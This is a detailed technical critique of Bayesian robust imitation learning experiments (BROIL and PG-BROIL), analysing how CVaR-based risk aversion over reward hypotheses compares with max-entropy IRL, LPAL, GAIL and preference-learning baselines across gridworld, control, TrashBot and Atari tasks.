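Both routes have their lowest return under the hypothesis that white cells carry a large penalty. The return version guards against that hypothesis by getting out quickly, even across red. If the demonstrator's own route also crossed six white cells, the detour has zero baseline regret under both hypotheses, while the shortcut does worse than the demonstrator when the white penalty is small. The baseline-regret version therefore takes the detour until λ reaches about 0.54. Brown and colleagues explain the results on their grid in the same way. The return version has to do well under hypotheses in which white has a large penalty and red only a slightly larger one, whereas red looks risky under baseline regret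 because the demonstrator visited only white cells.

The return version also departs from the demonstrated action in one state. One reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues suspected that the planner was indifferent between two actions there. The paper attributes the difference to the model of the demonstrator, which allows for occasional mistakes. At β = 10, hypotheses under which the demonstrated action is slightly wrong therefore keep a fair amount of probability, and some of them fall in the tail. Brown and colleagues found that the return version matched every demonstrated action when β was large.

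A user who sees the robot contradict its teacher can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the robot has found a real improvement or β was too low. Brown and colleagues report very similar results over a range of β values, so the overall pattern on the grid does not seem to depend on the choice of β.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

For comparison, Brown and colleagues ran two older methods on the grid. One was maximum entropy IRL, from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Many probability distributions over whole paths have expected feature counts equal to the demonstrator's. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the counts.

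In a deterministic environment such as the grid, that distribution gives each path a probability proportional to exp(w · f), where f holds the path's feature counts and w is the weight vector. To fit w, the algorithm computes the expected feature counts under the current weights, subtracts them from the demonstrator's, and moves w in the direction of the difference. When the difference is zero, w maximizes the probability of the demonstrations under this model. The policy then chooses each action with the total probability of the paths that begin with it.

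Every possible path has some probability, including pointless ones. Brown and colleagues multiplied the reward by β = 10 to make the method comparable with Bayesian IRL. If a white cell has a reward of −0.1, a path that takes one step away from the exit and one step back crosses two extra cells, so it is exp(−2), or about 0.14, times as probable as the direct path. If there are eight places to make such a detour, the eight detours together are slightly more probable than the direct path. On the grid, the policy sometimes cut through red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit.

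Part of this wandering may come from the adaptation. Brown and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at one, whereas the original algorithm can lengthen it, which makes the policy less random. If the demonstrated route is the best one under some reward, the original algorithm would keep lengthening the weights, and the policy would almost always take a route with the same feature counts as the demonstrated one.

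Ziebart and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to predict what people do. They fitted the model to GPS records of taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The most probable route under the model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route a driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model used in Bayesian IRL. Spreading probability over many routes is useful in a forecast because drivers vary, but a robot choosing its own route has no such reason to randomize. It could plan with the fitted weights and take the best path, but Brown and colleagues ran the random policy instead.

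According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later versions of the method have scaled to high-dimensional tasks such as simulated continuous control, while Bayesian IRL has not. The grid result is therefore weak evidence of how BROIL would compare with those later versions.

### Linear programming apprenticeship learning

The other comparison method was LPAL, the max-min method from *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008). The original version assumes that more of any feature is better, so its reward weights are nonnegative, and they sum to one. The worst such reward for a policy puts all its weight on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. LPAL maximizes this smallest margin over the demonstrator, using a linear program over occupancies much like BROIL's but without a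 posterior.

Brown and colleagues also allowed negative weights, so that the methods they compared had to learn from the demonstration which features were good. The best policy then minimizes the largest mismatch in any feature count.

On the grid, this means leaving faster than the demonstrator did counts as a fault. Suppose the demonstrator crossed five white cells, and the agent starts two cells from the exit. Walking straight out would leave it three visits short. To match the count, the agent could move forward with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise stay put, which gives an average of 2/0.4 = 5 visits. This delay would be justified only if white cells were rewarding, and the demonstrator's walk to the exit is evidence against that, which LPAL does not use. LPAL's policy on the grid always avoided red, but it was highly random and did not always finish quickly.

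(The LPAL constraints printed in the paper's appendix contain a sign error, which forces the mismatch to be the same for every feature. This makes no difference here if some policy can match the demonstrator exactly. The demonstrator never entered a red cell, so the smallest possible mismatch in red is zero, and the mismatch in white must then be zero as well.)

Allowing negative weights was reasonable. Syed and colleagues suggest adding the negative of each feature when the user doesn't know which ones are good, and that has the same effect. But a user who knew that both colours lowered the reward could have run the original method on this grid.

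The original might not have done much better, though. The demonstrator never visited red, and no policy can visit it less often, so the smallest margin can't rise above zero. Any policy that avoids red and crosses no more white cells than the demonstrator reaches that maximum, and LPAL's objective doesn't favor the fastest of them. Syed and colleagues describe it as a weakness that their method doesn't break such ties well. In their driving simulator, they used a demonstrator who drove fast but often hit other cars and left the road, and scored policies on randomly chosen rewards. The demonstrator averaged 8.25, LPAL 8.84, and an iterative algorithm with the same theoretical guarantee 9.83. The comparison could therefore have used a stronger max-min method than LPAL, one already available in 2008.

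### Scoring policies across the posterior

Brown and colleagues calculated each policy's return on the grid under every sampled reward hypothesis and sorted the returns from lowest to highest, without choosing one reward function as the true one. Choosing one could have decided the outcome in advance, because a small penalty for red favours the shortcut and a large one favours the detour. A conference reviewer praised evaluating the policies this way for keeping the analysis fair and clear.

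The return version of BROIL had returns that varied less across hypotheses than those of the other policies. The baseline-regret version stayed closer to the demonstrator's returns and had better tail performance relative to them. Maximum entropy IRL and LPAL did clearly worse than both versions, and they fell inside BROIL's efficient frontier when mean return was plotted against the CVaR of baseline regret.

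The LPAL and maximum entropy IRL policies could not have fallen outside BROIL's frontier, because BROIL computes that frontier exactly for the posterior used in the comparison. LPAL never uses the posterior, and maximum entropy IRL fits a single reward function. The ranking was therefore certain before the experiment, and only the size of the gap is informative. Much of that gap comes from wandering, which lowers return under almost any plausible reward and has little to do with attitudes to risk.

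A max-min planner restricted to the sampled hypotheses would have been a more useful baseline, since it would use as much information about the reward as BROIL does. Comparing the two would show how much CVaR adds once a method has a posterior. Planning with the most probable reward would also be a good baseline, because the agent would wander no more than BROIL's and the method would differ only in ignoring the uncertainty.

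The exact solutions show that the mean and the CVaR conflict in both problems, and the linear program finds the policies that trade one for the other most efficiently. But the problems were not a random sample of tasks. Brown and colleagues write that they constructed the grid "to clearly showcase the benefits of BROIL".

Scoring across the posterior also assumes that the posterior is right. To check this, one could draw a true reward at random, simulate a demonstrator who follows it, infer a posterior from the demonstration, and score each policy under the true reward. If the simulated demonstrator made mistakes in the way Bayesian IRL assumes, the average returns over many repetitions would match those from scoring across the posterior. The test would become informative if the demonstrator made different mistakes, such as always avoiding red out of habit, however much reward that lost.

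## Simulated control with a stated distribution over rewards

PG-BROIL is not guaranteed to find the best policy, so experiments are needed to check whether its policies grow more cautious as λ falls, as the exact solutions do. Javed and colleagues first tested this without demonstrations. They gave the algorithm a hand-written distribution over rewards, so inference errors could not affect the results. With no demonstrator to compare against, they measured performance by return.

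The agent had to learn each of three simulated tasks by trial and error, without a model of the dynamics:

- In CartPole, a cart moves left and right along a track while balancing a pole. The reward at each step is the cart's position (zero at the centre, positive to the right) multiplied by an unknown slope.
- In Pointmass navigation, a small robot pushes itself across a plane towards a known goal. Each step costs more the farther the robot is from the goal, and steps in a gray region bring an extra reward of unknown size. Javed and colleagues compare the region to grass that may hide mud or holes.
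- In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip towards a target on a table. The reward again penalizes distance, and a red circle brings an extra reward of unknown size. The circle stands for a part of the table where the arm might damage itself or break something.

| Task | Possible values of the unknown quantity, with probabilities | Mean | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 (1/7 each) | −0.4 | 0.95 |
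| Pointmass | −500 (0.05), −40 (0.05), 0 (0.2), 40 (0.3), 50 (0.4) | 5 | 0.96 |
| Reacher | −2 (0.1), 0 (0.1), 2 (0.8) | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The published description needs interpretation in two places. The equation for the Pointmass reward subtracts the gray-region term, which would turn −500 into a large bonus. But the text describes the region as favourable on average with a small chance of being very bad, so −500 must be the harmful value. For Reacher, the text gives the arm an "80% chance" of a bonus inside the circle. If the simulator redrew the bonus at every step, the risk would be aleatoric and λ would have no effect, but the values make sense as three separate reward hypotheses.

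### Only the worst hypothesis is in the tail

In all three tasks, the worst hypothesis fills the whole tail by itself:

| Task | Probability of the worst hypothesis | Size of the tail, 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.143 | 0.05 |
| Pointmass | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reacher | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The CVaR is therefore just the return under the worst hypothesis.

PG-BROIL's objective in these tasks is λ times the mean return plus 1 − λ times the worst return, so the experiments test a blend of mean-reward and max-min planning. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the max-min method reward-robust reinforcement learning. As in any max-min method, the probability of the worst hypothesis does not affect the worst-case part. If the −500 in Pointmass had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.05, with the extra 0.05 taken from the probability of the 50, the mean value of a gray step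 would fall from 5 to −22.5, but the CVaR of every policy would not change.

By contrast, the tails in Brown and colleagues' exact studies contained 20 hypotheses for machine replacement and 100 (or perhaps 15) for the grid, so no single hypothesis determined the CVaR.

More hypotheses would have made little difference in CartPole. Javed and colleagues describe the slope as uniformly distributed between −1 and 0.2, which the seven values roughly approximate. For a cart on the left of the track, the highest slopes are the worst. The worst 5% of the uniform distribution averages 0.17, close to the 0.2 that the seven values give. In Pointmass, a lower α would have made a much bigger difference. The tail average for a gray step is −500 at α = 0.96, −270 at α = 0.9 and −135 at α = 0.8.

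In CartPole and Pointmass, VaR also equals the worst return, so an algorithm that maximized VaR would have had the same objective. The two measures differ in Reacher, where exactly 90% of the distribution lies at 0 or above, so a step in the circle has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of −2.

### CartPole

The mean slope is −0.4, so a cart one unit left of centre receives an average reward of 0.4 per step. If the true slope is 0.2, it receives −0.2. One unit right of centre, the reward is −0.4 on average and −1 in the worst case. At the centre, the reward is zero whatever the slope. Javed and colleagues expected a risk-neutral agent to go left and a cautious one to stay near the centre.

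The results form a frontier of mean return against CVaR. As λ fell, the CVaR of the trained policies rose and their mean return fell, as intended.

The optimal policy switches abruptly at λ = 1/3. A policy's return under any slope is the slope times the sum of the cart's positions over the episode, so only the expected value of that sum matters. Each unit of the sum to the left adds 0.4λ − 0.2(1 − λ) to the objective, which is positive when λ is above 1/3. The best policy goes as far left as it can above that threshold and averages out at the centre below it. Policies between these two are optimal only at λ = 1/3, where they all tie. If the trained policies shifted gradually with λ, the cause was noisy or incomplete training, not the objective. The switch moves to about 0.59 if the code uses the published update, which gives the worst hypothesis too much weight.

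A high CVaR in this task doesn't prove careful control. Staying near the middle is only one of many best policies at low λ. A cart that goes far left in half its episodes and equally far right in the rest has an expected return of zero under every slope, just like a cart that never moves. The reward also includes nothing for keeping the pole up. In standard CartPole, an episode ends when the pole tips too far, so a cart that dropped its pole at once near the centre would also score about zero.

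### Pointmass navigation

Javed and colleagues show the robot's paths as well as a frontier. At high λ, the robot went straight through the gray region. At intermediate values such as 0.45, it partly avoided the region. At low λ, it took a longer path that avoided the region almost entirely.

Adding the mean and worst-case parts gives each gray step a value of 5λ − 500(1 − λ) in the objective:

| λ | Value of one gray step |
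|---|---|
| 0 | −500 |
| 0.2 | −399 |
| 0.45 | −273 |
| 0.8 | −96 |
| 1 | 5 |

The value is positive only for λ above 0.99. Below that, crossing is worthwhile only if it shortens the route enough. At λ = 0.8, for example, it must save more than 96 units of distance cost for each step in the region. Whether the robot crosses at high λ therefore depends on the layout of the map as well as the distribution over rewards.

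With these values, the mean return of a policy on the frontier exceeds its CVaR by 505 for every step it is expected to spend in the region. A policy that never enters the region has the same return under all five hypotheses, so its mean and CVaR are equal.

This was the task in which training went wrong at λ = 0, producing a policy with worse mean return and CVaR than the λ = 0.2 policy. With perfect optimization, the two policies should have been nearly the same. If the best policy at both settings avoids the region completely, both should take the shortest safe path. The simulator adds random noise to the robot's motion, so the robot must also leave some margin to avoid drifting into the region. The penalty for an accidental step into the region is 500 at λ = 0 and 399 at λ = 0.2, which justifies only a slightly wider margin at λ = 0.

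Javed and colleagues suspected that the cause was hypotheses switching in and out of the tail. That can happen here only in batches where no rollout enters the region, because −500 is the worst hypothesis in every other batch. The size of the penalty is another possible cause, because a rare loss of 500 makes gradient estimates noisy in any policy gradient method. Training ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty of 500 would help separate the two explanations. If PPO failed in the same way, the tail calculation would not be the cause.

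Later work suggests that max-min training need not be unstable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies agents that exploit flaws in their reward functions. It trains policies against a worst-case reward computed from a formula, and reports better worst-case performance and more stable results than earlier methods in several environments. Because its algorithm and tasks are different, its results do not explain what went wrong in Pointmass.

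### Reacher

Javed and colleagues report the share of episodes in which the arm entered the red circle. This share was highest at high λ and decreased as λ fell. They plot no frontier for this task, so the results do not show how much average return the arm lost by avoiding the circle.

Each step in the circle adds 1.4λ − 2(1 − λ) to the objective. This is −2 at λ = 0, −0.3 at λ = 0.5 and 1.4 at λ = 1, and it changes sign at λ ≈ 0.59. Below that value, the arm should enter the circle only if going around would lower the objective more. Above it, each step in the circle raises the objective. If the distance penalty inside the circle is below 1.4 per step, a risk-neutral arm does better by staying there than by passing through, and it may never reach the target. The share of episodes that enter the circle does not distinguish between these behaviours, because an arm that crosses the circle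 in two steps counts the same as one that stays for the whole episode.

Reacher needed much more training than Pointmass, with 800 batches of 4,000 steps (3.2 million steps) compared with 50 batches of the same size (200,000 steps).

### One uncertain region is equivalent to a fixed penalty

In Pointmass and Reacher, the hypotheses disagree about only one number, the value of a step in the region. A policy can't spend a negative number of steps there, so the order of the hypotheses from worst to best is the same for every policy that enters. The BROIL objective is then exactly the return under one fixed reward function, in which a step in the region is worth

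λ × (mean value) + (1 − λ) × (tail average of the value)

This holds at every α and for any number of hypotheses. An engineer could therefore get the same optimal policies from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm by setting the region's value to one of the penalties in the table above, such as −273 in Pointmass.

This limits what the two tasks can establish. They are good evidence that PG-BROIL computes the right kind of trade-off from a distribution and that a policy gradient method can act on it in continuous spaces. But unlike the machine-replacement and grid problems, they never require the agent to hedge between hypotheses that favour different actions. In CartPole, the worst slope changes when the cart's average position crosses the centre, but a cart that stays in place is already fully hedged. A harder test would put a gray region on each of two alternative routes, with some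 hypotheses making the first region dangerous and others the second. No fixed pair of penalties could then represent the objective for every policy, because the worst hypothesis would depend on the route.

In these tasks, Javed and colleagues compare PG-BROIL only with itself at different values of λ, and they score each policy with the same distribution they used to train it. This suits their question of whether λ controls the trade-off, which it did in all three tasks apart from the failure at λ = 0. These experiments do not test whether a robot could learn such a distribution, or how it would perform if the distribution were wrong.

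The Pointmass distribution would be particularly hard to learn from demonstrations on the same map. If the demonstrator crossed the gray region, that would nearly rule out −500, because Bayesian IRL makes crossing extremely improbable under that reward. A long detour would be evidence against 40 and 50, which together hold 70% of the probability. Demonstrations on a map without gray ground could leave the stated mixture of a likely benefit and a rare disaster unchanged, but they would carry no information about it, and the probabilities would come entirely from the prior.

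## Imitation experiments with a learned posterior

In three further experiments, Javed and colleagues had the agent infer its posterior from a few ranked demonstrations, then used PG-BROIL to train a policy on that posterior. In each task, the policy scored higher than policies from five other imitation methods. The margins are large, but caution about the reward is only one of several possible causes.

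### From a few preferences to twenty hypotheses

Bayesian REX inferred the posterior from pairwise preferences between demonstrations. When rewards are linear in features, it needs only the total of each feature along each demonstration. If the totals are f for one demonstration and f′ for the other, a person with reward weights w prefers the first with probability

exp(βw · f) / [exp(βw · f) + exp(βw · f′)]

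Suppose the only difference is five more pieces of trash picked up in the first demonstration. With β = 1, the preference for the first demonstration has a probability of 88% under a hypothesis that gives each piece a weight of 0.4, and 12% under one that gives it −0.4. This one comparison therefore changes the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of about seven.

Javed and colleagues kept 20 samples from a run of 20,000 steps, and the BROIL objective distributes its weight among them as follows:

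| Task | α | λ | Hypotheses in the tail | Weight on each of these | Weight on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Reacher | 0.9 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| Atari Boxing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

In Reacher, two sampled reward functions account for about 87% of the weight. Twenty samples are also too few to represent a tail reliably, because for a fixed policy, that many independent samples have a 36% chance of missing the worst 5% of the posterior entirely.

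### The five comparison methods

Behavioural cloning is the only one of the five methods that does not interact with the environment during training. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds a CVaR term to GAIL. That CVaR is over trajectories, so it addresses only aleatoric risk.

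Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) finds the single set of reward weights that makes the stated preferences most probable, then trains a policy with those weights. The Bayesian REX baseline infers a posterior as PG-BROIL does but trains on the mean reward.

Only the comparison with Bayesian REX isolates the effect of the risk-averse objective. PBRL uses the same preferences and features as PG-BROIL but has no posterior. Cloning, GAIL and RAIL differ from PG-BROIL much more. Javed and colleagues gave these three methods only the preferred demonstration from each pair, reasoning that this was fairer than training them to imitate the rejected ones too. The three methods therefore had no information about what to avoid, and they also lacked the hand-chosen reward features.

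In Reacher, this rule would remove only the worst demonstration. The researchers ranked six demonstrations and formed five pairs from neighbours in the ranking, so every demonstration except the worst is preferred in one pair. An imitator following the rule would therefore copy even the second worst. Cloning only the best demonstration would have been a useful extra baseline.

### TrashBot

In TrashBot, a robot moves around a white area with gray borders. It picks up a piece of trash by coming close to it, and another piece appears at a random place in the white area. One of the researchers steered the robot by remote control to produce three pairs of demonstrations. The researcher favoured picking up trash in the first pair, staying out of the gray borders in the second, and both in the third.

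Each reward hypothesis is a weighted sum of three binary features: being in the gray region (GRAY), being in the white region (WHITE) and picking up trash (TRASH). WHITE could mislead the learner because it is correlated with the preferred behaviour but is not the reason for the preference.

The results are averages over 10 random seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed and 100 steps per episode:

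| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the gray region |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Javed and colleagues trace the cloning failures to a demonstration in which the robot circles a piece of trash without picking it up. They attribute RAIL's poor result to its focus on chance events. The robot's movements in this task are deterministic, so there was little randomness for RAIL to guard against.

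GAIL trained for 200,000 steps, the same number as PG-BROIL, but that may have been too few for GAIL. In a separate test, the average amount of trash it collected rose from 2.27 pieces to 2.88 after 4.1 million steps and 3.32 after 16.4 million, while its average number of gray steps fell from 5.08 to 3.73 and then 0.35. Javed and colleagues write that longer training did not consistently improve both measures, although both averages improved each time. Even with 82 times as much training, GAIL collected far less trash than PG-BROIL.

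PG-BROIL's results in the table for that test also differ from those in the main table. After the same 200,000 steps, it collects 9.2 pieces and spends 2.04 steps in the gray region, compared with 8.4 and 0.1 in the main table. The appendix run cannot be one of the main table's ten. If ten seeds average 0.1 gray steps, their averages add up to about 1, so no single seed can average 2.04.

PG-BROIL collects the most trash in both tables, but whether it also avoids the gray region better than the other methods depends on which figure is representative. If it averages 2.04 steps there, it does worse than PBRL and Bayesian REX, both at 1.2, and much worse than GAIL, at 0.35 after its longest training.

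The standard deviations do not match either. PG-BROIL's is 0.5 pieces in the main table and 2.19 in the appendix, whereas GAIL's is 1.5 and 1.66. The main table may give the variation between seeds for PG-BROIL and between episodes for the other methods. The 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that PG-BROIL is more consistent.

### Reward for idling in the white region

Javed and colleagues found that the reward learned by PBRL gave a high weight to TRASH and a small positive weight to WHITE. They suggest that training got stuck in a local maximum, where the robot stayed in the white region and collected that small reward at every step. The mean reward used by Bayesian REX gave WHITE and TRASH roughly equal weights. In their view, this left the robot with little incentive to pick up trash, and it wandered over the whole white region and sometimes slid into the gray.

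WHITE had a negative weight in many of PG-BROIL's reward hypotheses. Idling loses reward under those hypotheses, so a risk-averse robot has to collect trash to offset the loss.

This explanation is incomplete, because a robot that picks up trash in the white region is still in the white region. If both features count at once, collecting trash doesn't reduce the WHITE reward, and the best policy under PBRL's reward or the mean reward still collects as much as possible. Invented weights of 0.4 for WHITE, 0.4 for TRASH and −0.2 for GRAY illustrate this. If every step counts as either white or gray, the averages in the main table give the Bayesian REX policy a reward of 39.9 per episode and PG-BROIL's policy 43.3. A successful optimizer of the mean reward would therefore have collected far more trash than Bayesian REX did. On this reading, the difference between 1.6 and 8.4 pieces comes largely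 from poor training and is little evidence of how much ignoring uncertainty hurts performance.

The conclusion changes if a step that picks up trash does not also count as a white step. With equal weights, both kinds of step would be worth the same, so an agent planning for the mean reward would have no reason to seek out trash. PG-BROIL's negative WHITE weights would then give it an advantage.

If the features overlap, the uncertainty about WHITE may not matter for the robot's decisions. Suppose every step is white or gray and every episode has 100 steps. Adding the same amount to the WHITE and GRAY weights then adds the same constant to every policy's return. Comparisons between demonstrations of equal length cannot reveal this constant, and no policy can change it.

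The constant can still determine which hypothesis is in the tail. A robot that spends nearly all its 100 steps in white and picks up eight pieces of trash will usually have its lowest return under the hypothesis with the most negative WHITE weight. In the one seed that Javed and colleagues analysed in detail, the WHITE and TRASH weights had a correlation of −0.46, so a hypothesis with a low WHITE weight tended to have a higher TRASH weight. PG-BROIL may have done well because the hypothesis in its tail happened to give a stronger training signal for trash. Repeating the experiment with baseline regret would help test this, because subtracting the demonstrator's return removes the constant.

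*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses a check that can distinguish a bad reward from bad training. It trains one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then scores both under the learned reward. In three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward consistently scored higher, so the learned reward was at fault. In one case, it rewarded a robot for moving into, past and behind a person's head. In TrashBot, the same check would show whether the PBRL and mean rewards score idling above PG-BROIL's behaviour.

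### Reacher with a changed layout

The second experiment again used the two-jointed arm and its region of unknown value. The demonstrations came from an agent at different stages of training, and the researchers ranked them by the true reward. In the demonstrations, the arm never entered the region, and the region was never near the target. During both policy training and testing, the target's position was random, and the region sometimes lay between the target and the arm.

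The reward hypotheses had two features, one for being in the target and one for being in the uncertain region. All of them gave the target a strongly positive weight, but the weight on the region ranged from −1 to +1. The results are averages over three seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed and 200 steps per episode:

| Method | Steps in the target | Steps in the uncertain region |
|---|---|---|
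| Behavioural cloning | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| PBRL | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 102.0 | 1.7 |

GAIL and RAIL also mostly stayed out of the region, with 2.3 and 2.1 steps in it. But this is easy for an arm that seldom reaches the target, where both methods averaged only about five steps or fewer.

The comparison with Bayesian REX is more convincing here than in TrashBot because both policies reached the target about equally well. If all 300 test episodes were independent, the difference of 7.5 target steps would be about 1.4 standard errors, and the difference of 11.8 steps in the region would be nearly six. The true uncertainty is larger because episodes from the same seed share a policy and there were only three seeds.

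According to Javed and colleagues, Bayesian REX and PBRL often entered the region because their rewards gave it a positive weight. The demonstrations provide no evidence for a positive weight. If the prior is symmetric about zero, the posterior on this weight is too, and its mean should be zero. The positive mean is probably an accident of keeping only 20 samples. It could as easily have been negative, and Bayesian REX would then have had a reason to avoid the region even without a risk measure.

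A mean-reward planner with a weight of exactly zero would still cross the region whenever it lay on the shortest path, so PG-BROIL's risk aversion would make a difference even with a perfect sample. But the difference in the table is partly due to sampling error. Estimating the mean from thousands of samples would show how much of the difference comes from that error.

Counting steps in the region as a fault also assumes that the region is harmful. In the earlier Reacher task, the same region had an 80% chance of giving a bonus, so an arm that avoided it would usually have lost reward. This experiment therefore shows that PG-BROIL avoids a region it has no evidence about, as intended. It doesn't show that PG-BROIL inferred the region's true value.

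The researchers also made the problem easier by giving the region its own feature, so the posterior can represent uncertainty about it. If the reward model had only a target feature, the region would count as ordinary table under every hypothesis, and no setting of λ would make the arm go around it.

### Atari Boxing

In the Atari game Boxing, two fighters try to punch each other, and the score is the number of hits the agent lands minus the number it takes. Javed and colleagues trained an agent for only five rounds of 4,000 steps, recorded four episodes and ranked them by score, which gave three preferences between episodes adjacent in the ranking. The reward hypotheses had features for hitting the opponent, getting hit and staying away from the opponent.

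The average scores over three seeds, with 100 test episodes each, were:

| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| GAIL | −0.2 | 5.8 |
| RAIL | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| PBRL | −15.0 | 8.2 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| PG-BROIL | 23.9 | 13.5 |

Cloning, GAIL and RAIL imitated near-beginners, so their scores around zero are unsurprising. Javed and colleagues explain that the rewards learned by PBRL and Bayesian REX assigned high value to hitting but did not account for the risk of being hit, and a fighter who always stays close takes many punches. PG-BROIL also gave weight to reward hypotheses that penalize being hit.

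That is a plausible reason for PG-BROIL's lead, but it does not explain why PBRL scored nearly 17 points lower than Bayesian REX when both rewards had the same fault. Either the reward weights differed in some important way, or training went worse for PBRL. Training a policy directly on the game score for the same number of steps would show how much of the shortfall is due to the learned rewards.

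Pessimism helped in Boxing because the mean reward underestimated the true penalty for being hit. If the mean had been about right, pessimism could just as easily have lowered performance. An agent that gives extra weight to the hypotheses with the largest penalties for being hit may keep its distance and therefore land few punches.

### Choosing λ by the reported score

Javed and colleagues chose the best-performing λ for TrashBot and Boxing using true scores, which an imitation learner would not have. This also inflates the reported results, because the best of several noisy averages is partly due to luck, and they mention no separate runs for choosing λ.

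If the researchers tried six equally good values of λ, the best of the six averages would, by luck alone, be expected to exceed the true average by about 1.3 standard errors. If the 0.5 in TrashBot is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error over ten seeds is 0.16 pieces and the inflation is about 0.2 pieces. In Boxing, if the whole standard deviation of 13.5 came from differences between seeds, the standard error over three seeds would be 7.8 points and the inflation about 10. PG-BROIL leads the next-best method by 5 pieces in TrashBot and 22 points in Boxing, so this kind of luck is unlikely to explain either result.

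Selecting λ by true score can also help PG-BROIL because each λ makes it train on a different blend of the sampled reward functions. Choosing the blend with the best true score uses information about the true reward that was unavailable to the other methods. A fairer control would train a separate policy on each of several sampled reward functions and report the one with the best true score. If that policy did as well as PG-BROIL, the benefit would come from choosing among rewards and not from hedging. Fixing λ before looking at any true scores would also avoid the problem.

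The λ labels may be slightly inaccurate. If the code follows the published update and picks the higher of two tied thresholds, the settings of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3 behave like 0.67, 0.11 and 0.22.

### Later comparisons

No independent rerun of these three experiments appears to have been published. Ruan and colleagues compare their own model with BROIL, but they use BROIL's linear-programming version. Their model also allows for errors in the estimated distribution over rewards, while BROIL uses its samples without allowing for such errors.

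*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the kind of confusion that TrashBot was meant to provoke. It proposes IMPEC, an active-learning method that tries to resolve the ambiguity through better comparisons instead of hedging against it. The study compared IMPEC with standard preference learning and two other active-learning methods on six tasks with misleading correlations, using five seeds for each. IMPEC's advantage was that its learned reward favored the misleading feature less often than the other methods' rewards, which did so fairly often. The statistical evidence for this advantage was modest, and IMPEC may be sensitive to errors in the preferences. The study did not test PG-BROIL, so it remains unclear whether a few well-chosen comparisons would have helped the TrashBot robot more than a cautious objective did.

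## Evidence from driving and robot navigation

Brown and colleagues motivate BROIL with the driving examples of the strange object on the road and the car that never merges, but they tested it only on machine replacement and the grid. None of Javed and colleagues' tasks involves driving either. The nearest evidence comes from studies that share part of BROIL's problem. In some, a robot or simulated car has an uncertain reward but the researchers choose its behaviour in another way, while in others a risk-averse agent knows its reward.

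### Ranking drivers after one demonstration

Brown and Niekum developed a way to score a policy under an uncertain reward. For each reward hypothesis sampled from the posterior, they calculate the policy's loss, which is how much less return it earns than the best possible policy under that hypothesis. They then estimate the value at risk (VaR) of this loss, for example its 95th percentile, so higher values are worse here.

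A percentile estimated from samples may be too low by chance, so a slightly higher value is reported as a confidence bound. With 2,000 samples, the 95th percentile is the 1,900th smallest loss, and a 95% confidence bound uses the 1,916th. This calculation assumes the samples are independent, but successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the margin may be too small.

In 200 random grid worlds, the average bound on policy loss after one demonstration was 0.94, and bounds of this kind held in 98% of trials. An older bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire gave 142.59 and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. With the discount factor and weight limits in these grids, no policy's loss can exceed 10, so a bound of 142.59 gives no information. The new bound depends on β, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bound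 was often too low at β = 50 but highly accurate for values up to 10.

The driving test used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road strip on each side. The car travels faster than the traffic and can stay in its lane or move left or right. Its reward depends on which lane or strip it is in and whether it is colliding with another car. Brown and Niekum generated one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They then scored three ready-made policies, averaging the results over 20 repetitions:

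| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | VaR bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The VaR bound ranked the policies in the right order, whereas the worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last. The worst-case bound equals the largest mismatch in any feature count, and the safe driver spent far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator. With a discount factor of 0.9, the counts for the five lanes and strips add to 10. A demonstrator who split the time evenly among three lanes would have a count of 3.3 for the right lane, compared with 10 for a car that never left it. That mismatch of 6.7 would determine the worst-case bound, even though the demonstration suggests that lanes matter much less than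 collisions.

This is good evidence that a posterior from one short demonstration can capture the preference that matters in traffic. It is weaker evidence for focusing on the tail, because the three policies differed so much in how often they crashed that ranking them by average loss over the posterior might have given the same order. The gap between 0.85 and 1.09 is small, and the published table does not show how much the bounds varied between repetitions.

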